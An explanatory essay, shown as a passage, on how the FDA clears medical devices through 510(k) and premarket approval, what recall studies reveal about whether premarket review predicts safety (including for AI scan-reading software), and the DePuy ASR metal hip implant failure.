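# When regulatory clearance fails to predict safety in deployed AI products

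## How a device is cleared and what a recall means

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. Medical devices include tongue depressors, hip implants, pacemakers and software, such as the artificial intelligence (AI) programs that read scans in hospitals. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the original statute. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe. Makers often do this without testing the product on patients.

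Some cleared devices later prove faulty, and their makers recall them. Half a century of clearances and recalls therefore provides a way to check whether assessing an AI system before sale can show how it will perform in use. That assumption is also made well outside medicine.

### Risk classes and routes to market

Before 1976, the FDA had to approve a new drug before it could be sold, but it had no such power over medical devices. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens recounted how that changed. Pacemakers, artificial heart valves and dialysis machines had come into wide use, and some failed badly. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, led to unintended pregnancies, serious infections and a few deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk.

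Class I devices need only "general controls", the rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing practice that apply to every manufacturer. Class II devices also need "special controls", such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III devices sustain life, matter substantially to health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk, and neither kind of control gives enough assurance for them. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives the tongue depressor, the powered wheelchair and the implantable pacemaker as examples of Classes I, II and III.

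A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA). The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, which generally requires a clinical trial. According to figures from 1987 congressional hearings, cited by Stevens, FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on a PMA application and 20 hours on a 510(k).

The 510(k) route began as an exception to premarket approval (PMA). Congress could not remove existing devices from hospitals while the FDA reviewed them, so it let them stay on the market. That alone would have given their makers a monopoly, so Congress also admitted new devices that were substantially equivalent to the old ones. It meant this as a temporary measure, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). But the FDA could not keep up with PMA reviews, and 510(k) became the usual route.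 A 1983 House report found that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new Class III devices had entered the market as substantially equivalent. Dubin and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2017 the FDA cleared 28,246 devices through 510(k) and gave 310 an original PMA.

De Novo classification fills a gap between the two. A device with nothing to compare it to automatically falls into Class III, however low its risk. The maker can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to place it in Class I or II instead, with data to support a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Since 2012, makers have been able to file this request without first having a 510(k) rejected. Later products can then use the 510(k) route by citing the new device as their point of comparison.

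### A 510(k) decision, step by step

*The 510(k) Program* (2014), FDA's guidance to industry and its own staff, presents the review as a flowchart with five decision points. The maker files at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the device.

A maker seeking 510(k) clearance begins by naming a predicate, the earlier device to which reviewers will compare the new one. The predicate may be a device on sale before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that was itself cleared through 510(k). Most makers choose a recent device, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier one. The law excludes any device that the FDA has taken off the market on its own initiative, or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. A voluntary recall by the maker does not disqualify a device, and under the guidance, applicants may choose whether to mention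 that their predicate had a design-related recall.

Reviewers then check that the two devices have the same intended use, or general purpose. The specific disease and patients may differ if this raises no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The guidance lists some changes that need particular attention, which are those from diagnosis to screening, from adults to children, and from hospital to home. In one example, a surgical device is cleared to destroy heart tissue, and its maker now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The technology is much the same, but treating the condition takes a far more extensive pattern of scars, which risks blocking the heart's signals. Only a study of patients can show whether the treatment works, so the device needs a PMA. Refusals over intended use are uncommon, making up about 10% of all findings of "not substantially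 equivalent".

Reviewers next compare the device's technology with the predicate's. If it is the same, the FDA clears the device. If it differs, reviewers decide whether the difference raises a question that did not apply to the predicate. A laser for dissecting embryos fails this test when the predicate is a mechanical cutter, because the laser's heat might harm the embryo and the cutter produces none. The FDA rarely refuses a device at this step either. The Institute of Medicine reported that about 15% of the Class II and III submissions decided in fiscal years 2005–2007 involved new technological characteristics, and that the FDA found 99.5% of those equivalent.

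Finally, reviewers assess the performance data. They judge whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and then whether the results show equivalence. By law they must ask for the least burdensome evidence needed to decide this, so they start with specifications, move on to bench tests such as software validation and then to animal or biocompatibility studies, and request clinical data only if the rest is not enough. In 2014 the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation was requesting clinical data for less than 10% of its 510(k)s. That figure excludes the separate office for laboratory tests and radiological products, so it is only a rough guide to scan-reading software. Under the guidance, a change in how software analyses a patient's anatomy or physiology may call for tests on actual patients.

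Suppose a company has built a program that flags suspected bleeding on head scans. The company names a rival's bleeding detector as the predicate, and the two products have the same intended use. The new program's neural network has a different design and was trained on different scans, but the safety question is the same for both products, namely how often they miss a bleed or raise a false alarm. The decision therefore depends on data, which the company may be able to supply by running the program on a few hundred stored scans.

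If the FDA refuses clearance for lack of data, the maker can file again with more. If it refuses because the device has no predicate, has a new intended use or raises a new kind of safety question, the maker must apply through PMA or, if the device is eligible, De Novo.

### Why equivalence is not a finding of safety

According to the FDA, the 510(k) standard is comparative, while a PMA relies on an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. If device C matches B, and B matches A, the comparison supports C's safety only to the extent that someone has established that A was safe.

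The *Lohr* case depended on this point. In October 1982 Medtronic told the FDA that it planned to sell the Model 4011, a lead that carries a pacemaker's electrical signal to the heart. The agency found the lead equivalent to older devices on 30 November. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her physician thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She sued under Florida law, and Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device barred the claim.

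The US Supreme Court let her suit go ahead. On the design of the lead, Stevens wrote for the Court that Medtronic exaggerated the importance of its clearance. He quoted the appeals court's remark that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that the FDA had never formally reviewed the design for safety or efficacy under the 1976 law. In its letter to Medtronic, the FDA had warned that clearance did not mean official approval and that suggesting otherwise would be misbranding.

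In 2009 the FDA commissioned the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to examine the 510(k) process. Its committee found that all predicates descend from devices on sale before 1976, and that nobody had systematically assessed those devices one by one. Expert panels had considered only the risks of each type of device when sorting them into classes. The committee concluded that 510(k) could not become a premarket evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It advised the FDA to gather the information needed to design a replacement that would combine premarket review with surveillance after sale, and advised Congress to then enact it.

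The committee saw no public-health crisis, and it thought that long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them. But it complained that the available data could not support firm conclusions either way. Its advice did not bind the FDA, and Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, replied that the process "should not be eliminated", according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*.

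Defenders of 510(k) think the slogan about equivalence misrepresents what reviewers do. In *A Delicate Balance*, Hall (2011) told a Senate committee that the FDA does consider safety in 510(k) decisions, and that many critics seemed unaware of it. Hall, a law professor, also advised a coalition of 510(k) companies and ran a device start-up, but the statute supports him on this point. If a device's technology differs from the predicate's, its maker must show that the device is "as safe and effective" as a legally marketed one. Congress added that wording in 1990, eight years after the FDA cleared Lohr's lead, although the agency regards the change as codifying what its reviewers already did. The FDA also says that it has already judged what level of control the predicate needs, and that it asks for more evidence as the differences grow.

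This answers the charge that reviewers ignore safety, but not the objection the Institute of Medicine committee made two decades after the 1990 amendment. A careful reviewer can catch a new device that is worse than its predicate, but is much less likely to catch one that shares its predicate's weakness. If the rival's bleeding detector has been tested only on stored scans from a few large hospitals, a new detector that performs as well on similar scans may pass review, and neither company will have learned how its program performs elsewhere.

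### What a recall records

A recall need not take a product off the shelf; correcting it where it stands, with a software patch for instance, can count too. Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, describes a recall as action to address a problem with a device that violates FDA law. The company may act on its own initiative, at the FDA's request or under its order. The FDA then grades the recall:

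- **Class I:** a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Hall's example is a tongue depressor contaminated with deadly bacteria.
- **Class II:** temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. A bedside monitor that occasionally freezes and needs a restart might fall here.
- **Class III:** harm is unlikely, as with a wrong catalogue number on a carton.

Recalls are numbered in the opposite order from device classes. Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, but the most serious recalls, such as that of the contaminated batch.

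Recalls are a rough measure of safety. A company may recall a product when the chance of a malfunction is below 1%, so many recalls involve no injury. A fault also leads to a recall only if somebody notices it. The FDA relies partly on adverse event reports from makers and hospitals, and Maisel lists their weaknesses: incomplete descriptions, heavy under-reporting, and no count of how many devices are in use. The reports also don't establish cause, since a maker must file one even if nobody has yet shown that the device caused the event.

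Many recalls also have causes that a reviewer could not have seen, such as production errors made after clearance. In Maisel's analysis of 510(k) recalls from 2003 to 2009, manufacturing errors accounted for 28.8% and device design for 28.4%. A high recall rate does not by itself mean the review was weak. In Dubin and colleagues' study, PMA devices, which are riskier to begin with, had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices.

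### Measuring accuracy before sale

For a program that reads scans, much of the evidence consists of accuracy figures. Testers run it on scans for which they have a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth, such as the agreed reading of several radiologists. Three measures recur:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the program flags. If it flags 90 of 100 scans that show bleeding, its sensitivity is 90%.
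- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If it stays silent on 90 of 100 scans without bleeding, its specificity is 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. If 30 of its 100 alerts turn out to be real bleeds, its PPV is 30%.

Sensitivity and specificity each look at one group of patients, those with the condition or those without. PPV mixes the groups, so it depends on how common the condition is. Writing *p* for the share of scans that show it:

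PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 90% on a test set in which half the scans show bleeding. In an emergency department where 5% of scans do, the same program's PPV drops to about 32%, so about two in three alerts are false. A doctor who knows only the test-set figure will expect far fewer false alerts.

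### Two meanings of "predict"

Regulators in many countries use the term "conformity assessment" for any check before sale, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets set requirements. Examples include a 510(k) review and certification by a private inspection body in Europe. The question of whether such a check predicts performance can mean two things, and each requires different evidence.

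One question is whether, across many devices, the evidence at clearance distinguishes those that later fail from those that do not. Answering it requires data on a large number of devices, including facts from their files (such as the age of the predicate or whether the maker tested on patients) and an outcome such as recall. Any such study can compare only devices that passed, because those the FDA turned away never reached patients and nobody knows how they would have fared.

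The other question is whether a single product's accuracy in use matches the accuracy measured before sale. To answer it, a researcher needs two measurements of the same version of the program, one from the maker's tests and one from a working hospital, using comparable reference standards, but doesn't need recall data.

A product can do well on accuracy and badly on recalls, or the reverse. A bleeding detector's sensitivity might fall from 90% to 75% at a new hospital without leading to a recall, because nobody there rechecks the scans it didn't flag. Another detector might stay as accurate as before but face a Class I recall because a software fault attaches its alerts to the wrong patients. A study of recalls would miss the lost sensitivity, and a study of accuracy could easily miss the misdirected alerts.

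## What two decades of recall studies show

Since about 2010, researchers have used recalls to study whether the FDA's premarket review separates safe devices from unsafe ones. The dispute began over 510(k) clearance, with critics counting the cleared devices on the FDA's recall lists and defenders replying that the vast majority of cleared devices never appeared there. Later studies followed devices over time, looked for warning signs in the evidence behind them, and traced the recall history of their predicates.

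### Recall counts and the missing denominator

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, looked up how each device on the FDA's list of high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Of the 113 recalls, 80 (71%) were of devices with 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) were of devices with PMA, and eight were of devices exempt from FDA review. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the regulatory process needed reform.

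The 71% figure doesn't account for how many devices each route put on the market. About 99% of new devices arrive through 510(k), so if the two routes produced equally safe devices, roughly 99% of recalls should involve cleared ones. PMA devices, about 1% of the total, accounted for 19% of the recalls on the list.

Hall, the law professor who defended 510(k) before a Senate committee, objected to such comparisons in April 2011, two months after the study appeared online. The FDA was receiving around 3,500 510(k) submissions a year and only 20 to 40 PMA applications, so Hall argued that a larger number of recalls for cleared devices proved nothing. To estimate a recall rate, Hall counted 89 Class I recalls of cleared devices between 2005 and 2009, leaving out six counterfeit or sham products. The FDA had received 39,747 submissions between 2000 and 2009, an average of 19,873 per five years.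 The recalls equal 0.45% of that average, so about 99.5% of submissions led to no Class I recall.

Hall disclosed to the senators the work for 510(k) companies and the device start-up, which was developing heart-rhythm devices, a type that generally needs PMA. The private Kauffman Foundation paid for the research, and Hall said it allowed complete academic freedom.

The 99.5% figure is approximate, as Hall acknowledged, because a device recalled in 2007 may have been cleared many years earlier. It also reflects only Class I recalls. Hall defended that choice by arguing that Class I covers every recall with a meaningful risk to patients. But some devices in Class II recalls have done great harm, including DePuy's ASR metal hip implant. Class II made up 88% of device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and Class I about 9%, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device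 Recalls* (2025).

Hall also sorted the 118 Class I recalls across all routes by cause. Manufacturing errors accounted for 40, design for 32, software design for ten, inadequate instructions or warnings for eight, and suppliers and sterilisation for seven each. Hall classed 61 as problems that arose after the device went on sale and 51 as problems that a premarket review could in theory have found. The remaining six were the counterfeit and sham products. Excluding those six, Hall attributes about 55% of the recalls to problems that no change in premarket review could have prevented.

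For cleared devices alone the split was closer, at 46 to 43, so nearly half of their Class I recalls involved something a reviewer might have caught. Hall nevertheless told the senators that more clinical testing before sale would not reduce Class I recalls, because over 90% of them were failures of a company's quality system. That system includes design controls and bench testing, so a badly designed pump counts as a quality failure in Hall's scheme, even though a trial might have exposed the bad design. Hall also personally decided the cause of each recall. A blind recoding of 10% of the recalls matched the original decisions, which shows that Hall was consistent, but not that another researcher would have agreed.

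Recall studies could differ even on basic counts. Using FDA recall data for the same five years, Hall attributed 95 of 118 recalls to 510(k) devices, while Zuckerman and colleagues attributed 80 of 113.

Studies continued to count recalls without comparable figures for devices that were never recalled. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, described a 2024 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* of 137 Class I recalls affecting 157 heart devices between 2013 and 2022. About 71% of the devices had been cleared through 510(k). Researchers could confirm that only 30 of the 157 had undergone clinical testing before sale, and just seven of those 30 were cleared devices. That is roughly 6% of the cleared devices in the sample, but the figure doesn't show that a lack of testing led to the recalls. The FDA seldom asks for clinical data in a 510(k), so untested devices would make up most of almost any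 sample of cleared devices, recalled or not. Finding out whether testing helps prevent recalls also requires knowing how often makers tested the devices that were never recalled.

### Following devices over time

In 2021, Dubin and colleagues tried to fix these problems. They listed all 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or gave an original PMA between 2008 and 2017 and tracked each one to the end of 2019, so each device had between two and twelve years in which to fail. They expected cleared devices to carry a greater risk than those with an original PMA.

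They compared hazards. The hazard of recall is the rate at which devices that have so far escaped a recall get their first one. Measuring it this way stops a device that has been on sale for eleven years from looking worse than one that has been on sale for two. Their statistical model, a Cox regression, assumes that one group's hazard is a constant multiple of the other's:

hazard for PMA devices = 2.74 × hazard for 510(k) devices

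The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.19 to 3.44. For Class I recalls alone, the multiple was 7.30. Its interval was wide, from 4.39 to 12.13, because only 16 PMA devices had such a recall.

Nine years after clearance, 12.6% of cleared devices had had a recall. With a hazard ratio of 2.74, the model implies that about 31% of PMA devices would have had one by then (1 − 0.874^2.74 ≈ 0.31), close to Dubin and colleagues' direct estimate of 32.0%. For Class I recalls, the nine-year figures were 0.9% for cleared devices and 5.8% for PMA devices.

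Dubin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found the opposite. In the first, cleared devices were 11.5 times as likely as PMA devices to be recalled, and in the second they were twice as likely to face a high-risk recall. Dubin and colleagues suspect that both studies inflated the number of PMA devices. The maker of a PMA device can change it by filing a supplement to the original application, and the FDA treats the result as the same device. Counting every supplement as a device gives a much larger denominator and a much lower recall rate. The second study counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years and put the probability of a Class I recall at 0.45%, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 over ten years and put it at about 6%. Hall had also included supplements when reporting that over 99.5% of PMA submissions led to no Class I recall.

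### Why the riskier route has more recalls

The hazard ratio of 2.74 is confounded by risk, because how dangerous a device is influences both its regulatory route and its chance of a recall. PMA devices are riskier to begin with, so they would have more serious recalls even if they broke down no more often than others. A battery that runs down early, for example, is an inconvenience in a hearing aid but an emergency in an implanted heart pump. The ratio therefore does not mean that clinical trials make devices less safe. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) interpret the result the same way in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway*.

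PMA devices also get closer monitoring. The FDA often requires makers to keep studying them after approval, and a study that examines every patient at fixed intervals will find faults that a busy hospital might never report. Because of this confounding by detection, more recalls may reflect better monitoring, and a device can look safe for years if nobody follows it up.

The FDA also records recalls differently for approved and cleared devices. If a change made through a PMA supplement introduces a fault, the database lists the recall under the original PMA. A significant change to a cleared device needs a new 510(k) with its own number. One PMA entry can therefore include faults from many versions of a product, while a cleared product's versions are spread over several entries.

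Manufacturers often change medical devices after approval. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) followed 373 PMA devices approved between 2008 and 2019 and found 10,776 supplements. Most concerned manufacturing, but 1,635 changed the design or components. Only 1.2% of the supplements were of the one type that requires clinical data. Manufacturers recalled 97 of the devices (26%), and each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The researchers warn that the link may not be causal, since a heavily used device may attract both more modifications and more recalls. Still, two well-known failures, the Sprint Fidelis and Riata defibrillator leads, fit the pattern. The FDA had approved both through supplements to devices from the mid-1990s, and hundreds of thousands of patients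 worldwide had received them before the recalls of 2007 and 2011.

No one has compared similar devices randomly assigned to clearance or premarket approval (PMA), and because the FDA sorts devices by risk, few similar devices have gone through different routes. Dubin and colleagues' result undermines the claim that cleared devices are more likely than PMA devices to be recalled, but it cannot show how many recalls the FDA would have prevented by requiring trials of the devices it cleared.

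The study found that 10.7% of the cleared devices had been recalled by the end of 2019. Dhawan and colleagues extended the count to 48,376 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 and found a similar rate, 11.1%. Rates vary by field. In the 2021 study, radiology was the only specialty with a significantly higher hazard of recall than orthopaedics, 1.57 times as high. Makers had recalled 577 of the 3,577 radiology devices (16.1%), but only six of those had a Class I recall. Hall, who counted only Class I recalls, had named radiology as a field with remarkably few.

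### Recalled predicates as a warning sign

Comparing the two routes cannot show which cleared devices will fail. Two studies in the same January 2023 issue of *JAMA* looked for warning signs in those devices' predicates.

In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) used a text-reading algorithm to extract the predicates from public documents on 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. The devices cited an average of 2.6 predicates each. By the end of 2020, makers had issued Class I or Class II recalls for 4,007 of the devices (11.4%).

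Most devices (93.9%) cited predicates with no ongoing recalls, while 0.8% cited predicates with three or more. Devices in the second group were 9.31 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (confidence interval 2.84 to 15.77). This is an increase of 81% relative to the average recall rate of 11.4%.

The association is strong but of little use to a reviewer. About 280 devices (0.8%) had three ongoing predicate recalls. If roughly 20% of them were later recalled, they would account for fewer than 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices. As a test for future recalls, three ongoing predicate recalls would therefore have a positive predictive value of about 20% and a sensitivity between 1% and 2%. A reviewer who rejected every such device would block about four devices that would not be recalled for each one that would, and would still miss almost all future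 recalls.

A recall remains "ongoing" until the FDA formally ends it. GAO found that 74% of the closures it examined, for recalls begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, missed the FDA's three-month target. Some predicates with an ongoing recall may therefore have had their fault corrected long before.

Everhart and colleagues also found smaller associations. Devices with more cited predicates had somewhat more recalls, while those whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer, perhaps because an older product's faults have had time to emerge. The second finding does not fit well with the common worry about chains of ageing predicates. The researchers called their work exploratory and did not claim that any of these features causes recalls.

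In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. They also found that 104 of the 156 devices had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Nearly half of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

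These percentages alone would raise the denominator problem again, so the researchers built a comparison group of matched predicates without such recalls. Devices descended from a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.40 times as likely to have one themselves (confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

The descendants may have inherited a flaw from their predicates, but other explanations would produce much the same pattern. Some products are hard to make safely whatever predicate they cite. In Hall's data, external defibrillators and infusion pumps accounted for 28% of all Class I recalls, and a new infusion pump will normally cite an older one. A maker can also cite its own earlier model, so that predicate and descendant share a factory, a supplier and a company policy on when to recall. Matching can reduce such differences, but only those that researchers have measured.

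A sixfold difference in risk is a good reason for a regulator to examine a submission more closely, whether the problem lies in the design or in the maker's factory. The cause matters more when the regulator chooses a remedy. Barring makers from citing recalled devices as predicates would help if new devices copy old flaws, but it would do little if the flaws come from the factory and the maker could cite a different predicate for the same device.

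### Stronger evidence before sale

Equivalence review might predict recalls poorly because it requires so little evidence. PMA devices provide a partial test of that idea, since their makers normally have to run trials. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues' *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (2026) covered 193 therapeutic PMA devices approved between 2014 and 2023, nearly three-quarters of them implants. Kadakia and Everhart took part in the study.

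In *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation*, Craven (2026) reported for the regulatory affairs society RAPS that 35.2% of the devices had had a serious recall by July 2025, and 10.4% had had at least one Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months.

Few features of the devices or their evidence were associated with recalls. Devices that support or sustain life had more Class I recalls than others (23.3% vs. 4.5%), as would be expected from confounding by risk. Devices that the FDA required to be studied after approval had more serious recalls (40.0% vs. 22.6%). This could be because the FDA ordered studies of devices it was already concerned about, or because the studies uncovered faults.

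Class I recall rates also varied with the design of the main trial. These recalls affected 33.3% of devices tested without a control group, 12.4% of those compared with non-concurrent controls, such as earlier patients, and 6.3% of those compared with a group treated at the same time. The figures give only tentative support for better trials, because just 20 devices in the whole study had a Class I recall, leaving few cases in each category. The most dangerous devices may also be the hardest to test against a control group, which could explain some of the difference.

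Mooghali and colleagues concluded that the lack of other associations "underscores the limitations of premarket evaluation alone in predicting postmarket safety". The conclusion is reasonable, but a study of only 193 devices can miss real associations. If a feature split the devices into two equal groups, the true difference in serious recall rates would need to be about 19 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference the size of the one Everhart and colleagues found would probably go undetected.

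A PMA doesn't guarantee strong evidence either. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a systematic review from 2012, summarised an analysis of 123 studies behind approvals of heart devices. Only 27% of the studies were randomised and 14% were blinded, and 88% of their main outcomes were surrogate measures, which stand in for outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival. The PMA record therefore reflects trials of mixed quality, and consistently rigorous trials might predict safety better.

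### Where the faults began

Hall attributed most Class I recalls to problems that arose after sale. Mooghali and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their study, 71.7% of recalls had premarket causes, 10.6% had postmarket causes, and the rest fit neither category. Both findings can be true because the studies covered different recalls.

Hall studied Class I recalls of all kinds of devices, most of which had been cleared through 510(k). Some had been on sale for years before the factory produced a bad batch. Mooghali and colleagues studied high-risk devices used for treatment and approved since 2014, and they included less severe recalls. These devices were newer, and design faults may appear in a device's first few years, while manufacturing mistakes can happen for as long as it is made.

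Differences between the samples explain only part of the gap. Hall's data included 16 recalls of PMA devices, and even among those, Hall classed nine as postmarket and seven as premarket. The definitions must also have differed. Hall counted every manufacturing error as postmarket. In Mooghali and colleagues' study, faults in process control (how a factory makes the product) caused 18.6% of recalls. That is more than the study's entire postmarket share, so they cannot have classed all such faults as postmarket.

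Either choice is defensible. A factory may make one bad batch three years after approval, or it may have used an inadequate process from the first day. The FDA's records often don't show which happened. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues found that the agency has 44 root-cause codes, some of which overlap, such as "device design" and "component design". In one recall, a manufacturer warned that its device for treating brain aneurysms might fracture during implantation. The FDA listed the cause as process control, but someone reading the manufacturer's notice might well have blamed the design.

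Premarket testing may also be unable to find a fault that exists before sale. Hall noted that risks as low as 1 in 20,000 had led to Class I recalls. If a fault harms one patient in 20,000, a trial of 300 patients has about a 1.5% chance of including one of them. If it harms one in 1,000, the chance is 26%. The fault is in the design at approval but becomes visible once thousands of people have the device. This is how Mooghali and colleagues could trace most recalls to the period before sale yet find little in the premarket evidence that predicted them.

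Hall therefore needs a different basis for the argument. Even when a design was faulty from the start, trials may fail to prevent many recalls because they are too small and too short. A larger trial would catch some of these faults, but only ordinary use involves enough patients to reveal the rarest ones.

### What recalls leave out

All these studies use recalls as a proxy for the harm that devices do, which is harder to measure. Hall considered using adverse event reports instead but found the data "hopelessly inaccurate and incomplete". Recalls at least leave a public record with a date and a severity class. But a recall happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to act on it.

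The company almost always decides whether to recall a device. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of cases and the FDA in nearly all the rest. The FDA can order a recall, but it has done so only four times since it gained the power in 1990, most recently in 1992. A company that investigates every complaint may therefore have more recalls than a careless one.

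In one of GAO's examples, a warming blanket for hypothermia patients overheated and burned people's skin. The law required the maker to report the burns, but it had not passed on the complaints and had no proper procedure for doing so. An FDA investigator discovered the burns during a factory inspection in 2023. The agency sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall followed that December. Without the inspection, researchers might still count the blanket as a device that was never recalled.

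Problems can still be hidden in reports that reach the FDA. For decades the agency let some makers send quarterly spreadsheets of incidents instead of individual reports. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, writes that the agency announced the end of that programme in 2019 but continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public. Kenner was reporting on a study of these summaries in *The BMJ*. In 57% of them, the maker described an event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

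Heavy use makes a fault easier to find. If a device fails once in 20,000 uses, a hospital chain that uses it a million times will see about 50 failures. A specialist clinic that uses an equally reliable device 1,000 times has about a 5% chance of seeing any. The more heavily used device is therefore more likely to be recalled. The FDA's recall and clearance databases do not include how often each device is used, so Dubin and colleagues could not adjust for it.

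Each recall also counts as one event, whatever its size. Dhawan and colleagues cite a recall of two laser units because the console label lacked a required danger symbol. They also cite Allergan's 2019 recall of more than four million textured tissue expanders, used in breast reconstruction, because of a higher incidence of a rare lymphoma. These recalls have different severity classes, but the class can mislead. Dubin and colleagues judged that the DePuy hip implant, which had a Class II recall, had affected public health far more than a surgical stapler that was cleared in the same year and had a Class I recall.

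Some harmful products leave the market without a recall. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, after years of safety concerns, and the FDA's database contains no formal recall for it. In their later study of 373 PMA devices, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues found 32 that had been withdrawn and did not count them as recalls. One was a stomach balloon for weight loss, which its maker withdrew after the FDA warned doctors about reports of pancreatitis and deaths.

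Missed diagnoses are especially hard to trace to a device. If a program misses a tumour and a doctor finds it a year later, the doctor may think the tumour is new, or that whoever read the original scan missed it.

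## A hip implant cleared without a clinical trial

A failed hip implant is easier to count than a missed tumour, because a surgeon usually has to operate again to replace the implant. Several countries keep registries of these repeat operations, so researchers know an unusual amount about the failure of the ASR, a metal hip made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. About 93,000 patients received one before DePuy recalled it worldwide in August 2010.

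The ASR (articular surface replacement) came in two versions. In the resurfacing version, the surgeon keeps the top of the thigh bone and caps it with metal. In the ASR XL, a conventional total hip replacement, the surgeon cuts off the top of the bone and inserts a metal stem with a large metal ball. Both versions used the same metal cup, according to a New York Times article reposted by the law firm CaseyGerry. Only the XL was sold in the United States, which had about a third of all ASR patients.

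### How the metal did its damage

Most artificial hips have a metal ball in a plastic cup. The plastic wears away, especially in young and active patients, so makers looked for a harder material. If a metal ball and cup are smooth enough, a thin layer of fluid keeps them apart, and in theory they barely wear. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation for *The BMJ*, describes how the ASR departed from that theory.

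The ASR had a shallow cup with a rim on the inside. In a 2005 debate, Derek McMinn, who had designed a rival hip implant, argued that these features would increase wear and leave surgeons less room for error. Three years later, David Langton, a surgical researcher in north-east England, reported that the edge of the cup was rubbing against the ball.

The rubbing released cobalt and chromium particles and ions, which caused inflammation that could destroy the muscle around the joint, and sometimes the bone. In 2007 Langton's colleague Tony Nargol, a surgeon at the University Hospital of North Tees, reopened the hips of patients with groin pain and found what looked like pus, but cultures showed no infection. Some ASR patients had 100 times the normal concentration of metal in their blood. Metal also came off where the ball joined the stem, according to Nargol's talk in a conference report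 by the NHS Implant Analysis Service (2025).

DePuy blamed surgeons for positioning the cup badly. Position does matter, but in 18 of 29 failures that Nargol described, the cup was within the recommended range of angles. Stephen Graves, who directed Australia's joint replacement registry, wrote in *What is happening with hip replacement?* (2011) that nobody had yet established why the ASR wore so fast.

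Before selling the ASR, DePuy tested it on simulators, machines that move the ball in the cup and measure the wear. A simulator has no living tissue, so it can show how much metal comes off but not how a patient's body will react. It also reproduces edge wear only if engineers set up the cup to cause it. European rules at the time did not require a trial on patients. Only DePuy and BSI, the British company that certified the implant, had the test results, so outside researchers could not check how demanding the tests had been.

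As the first lawsuit over the hip implant went to trial, Bloomberg reported that Johnson & Johnson had changed its approval criteria after the implant failed testing, according to RAPS's *Bloomberg: After Failing Testing, J&J Altered Approval Criteria* (2013).

### Ninety-five ancestors

Congress's temporary exception let metal-on-metal hips, which were Class III devices, still use 510(k) instead of premarket approval (PMA). In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a timetable for ending the exception, but it still covered 19 types of device in December 2012, according to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013).

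DePuy applied in March 2004, and the FDA cleared the cup and ball on 5 August 2005, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. In its *510(k) Summary* (2005), DePuy Orthopaedics based its case on similarities in design, materials and intended use to three product lines: a metal cup liner of its own, a metal hip made by Wright Medical, and the sleeve DePuy used to attach the ball to the stem.

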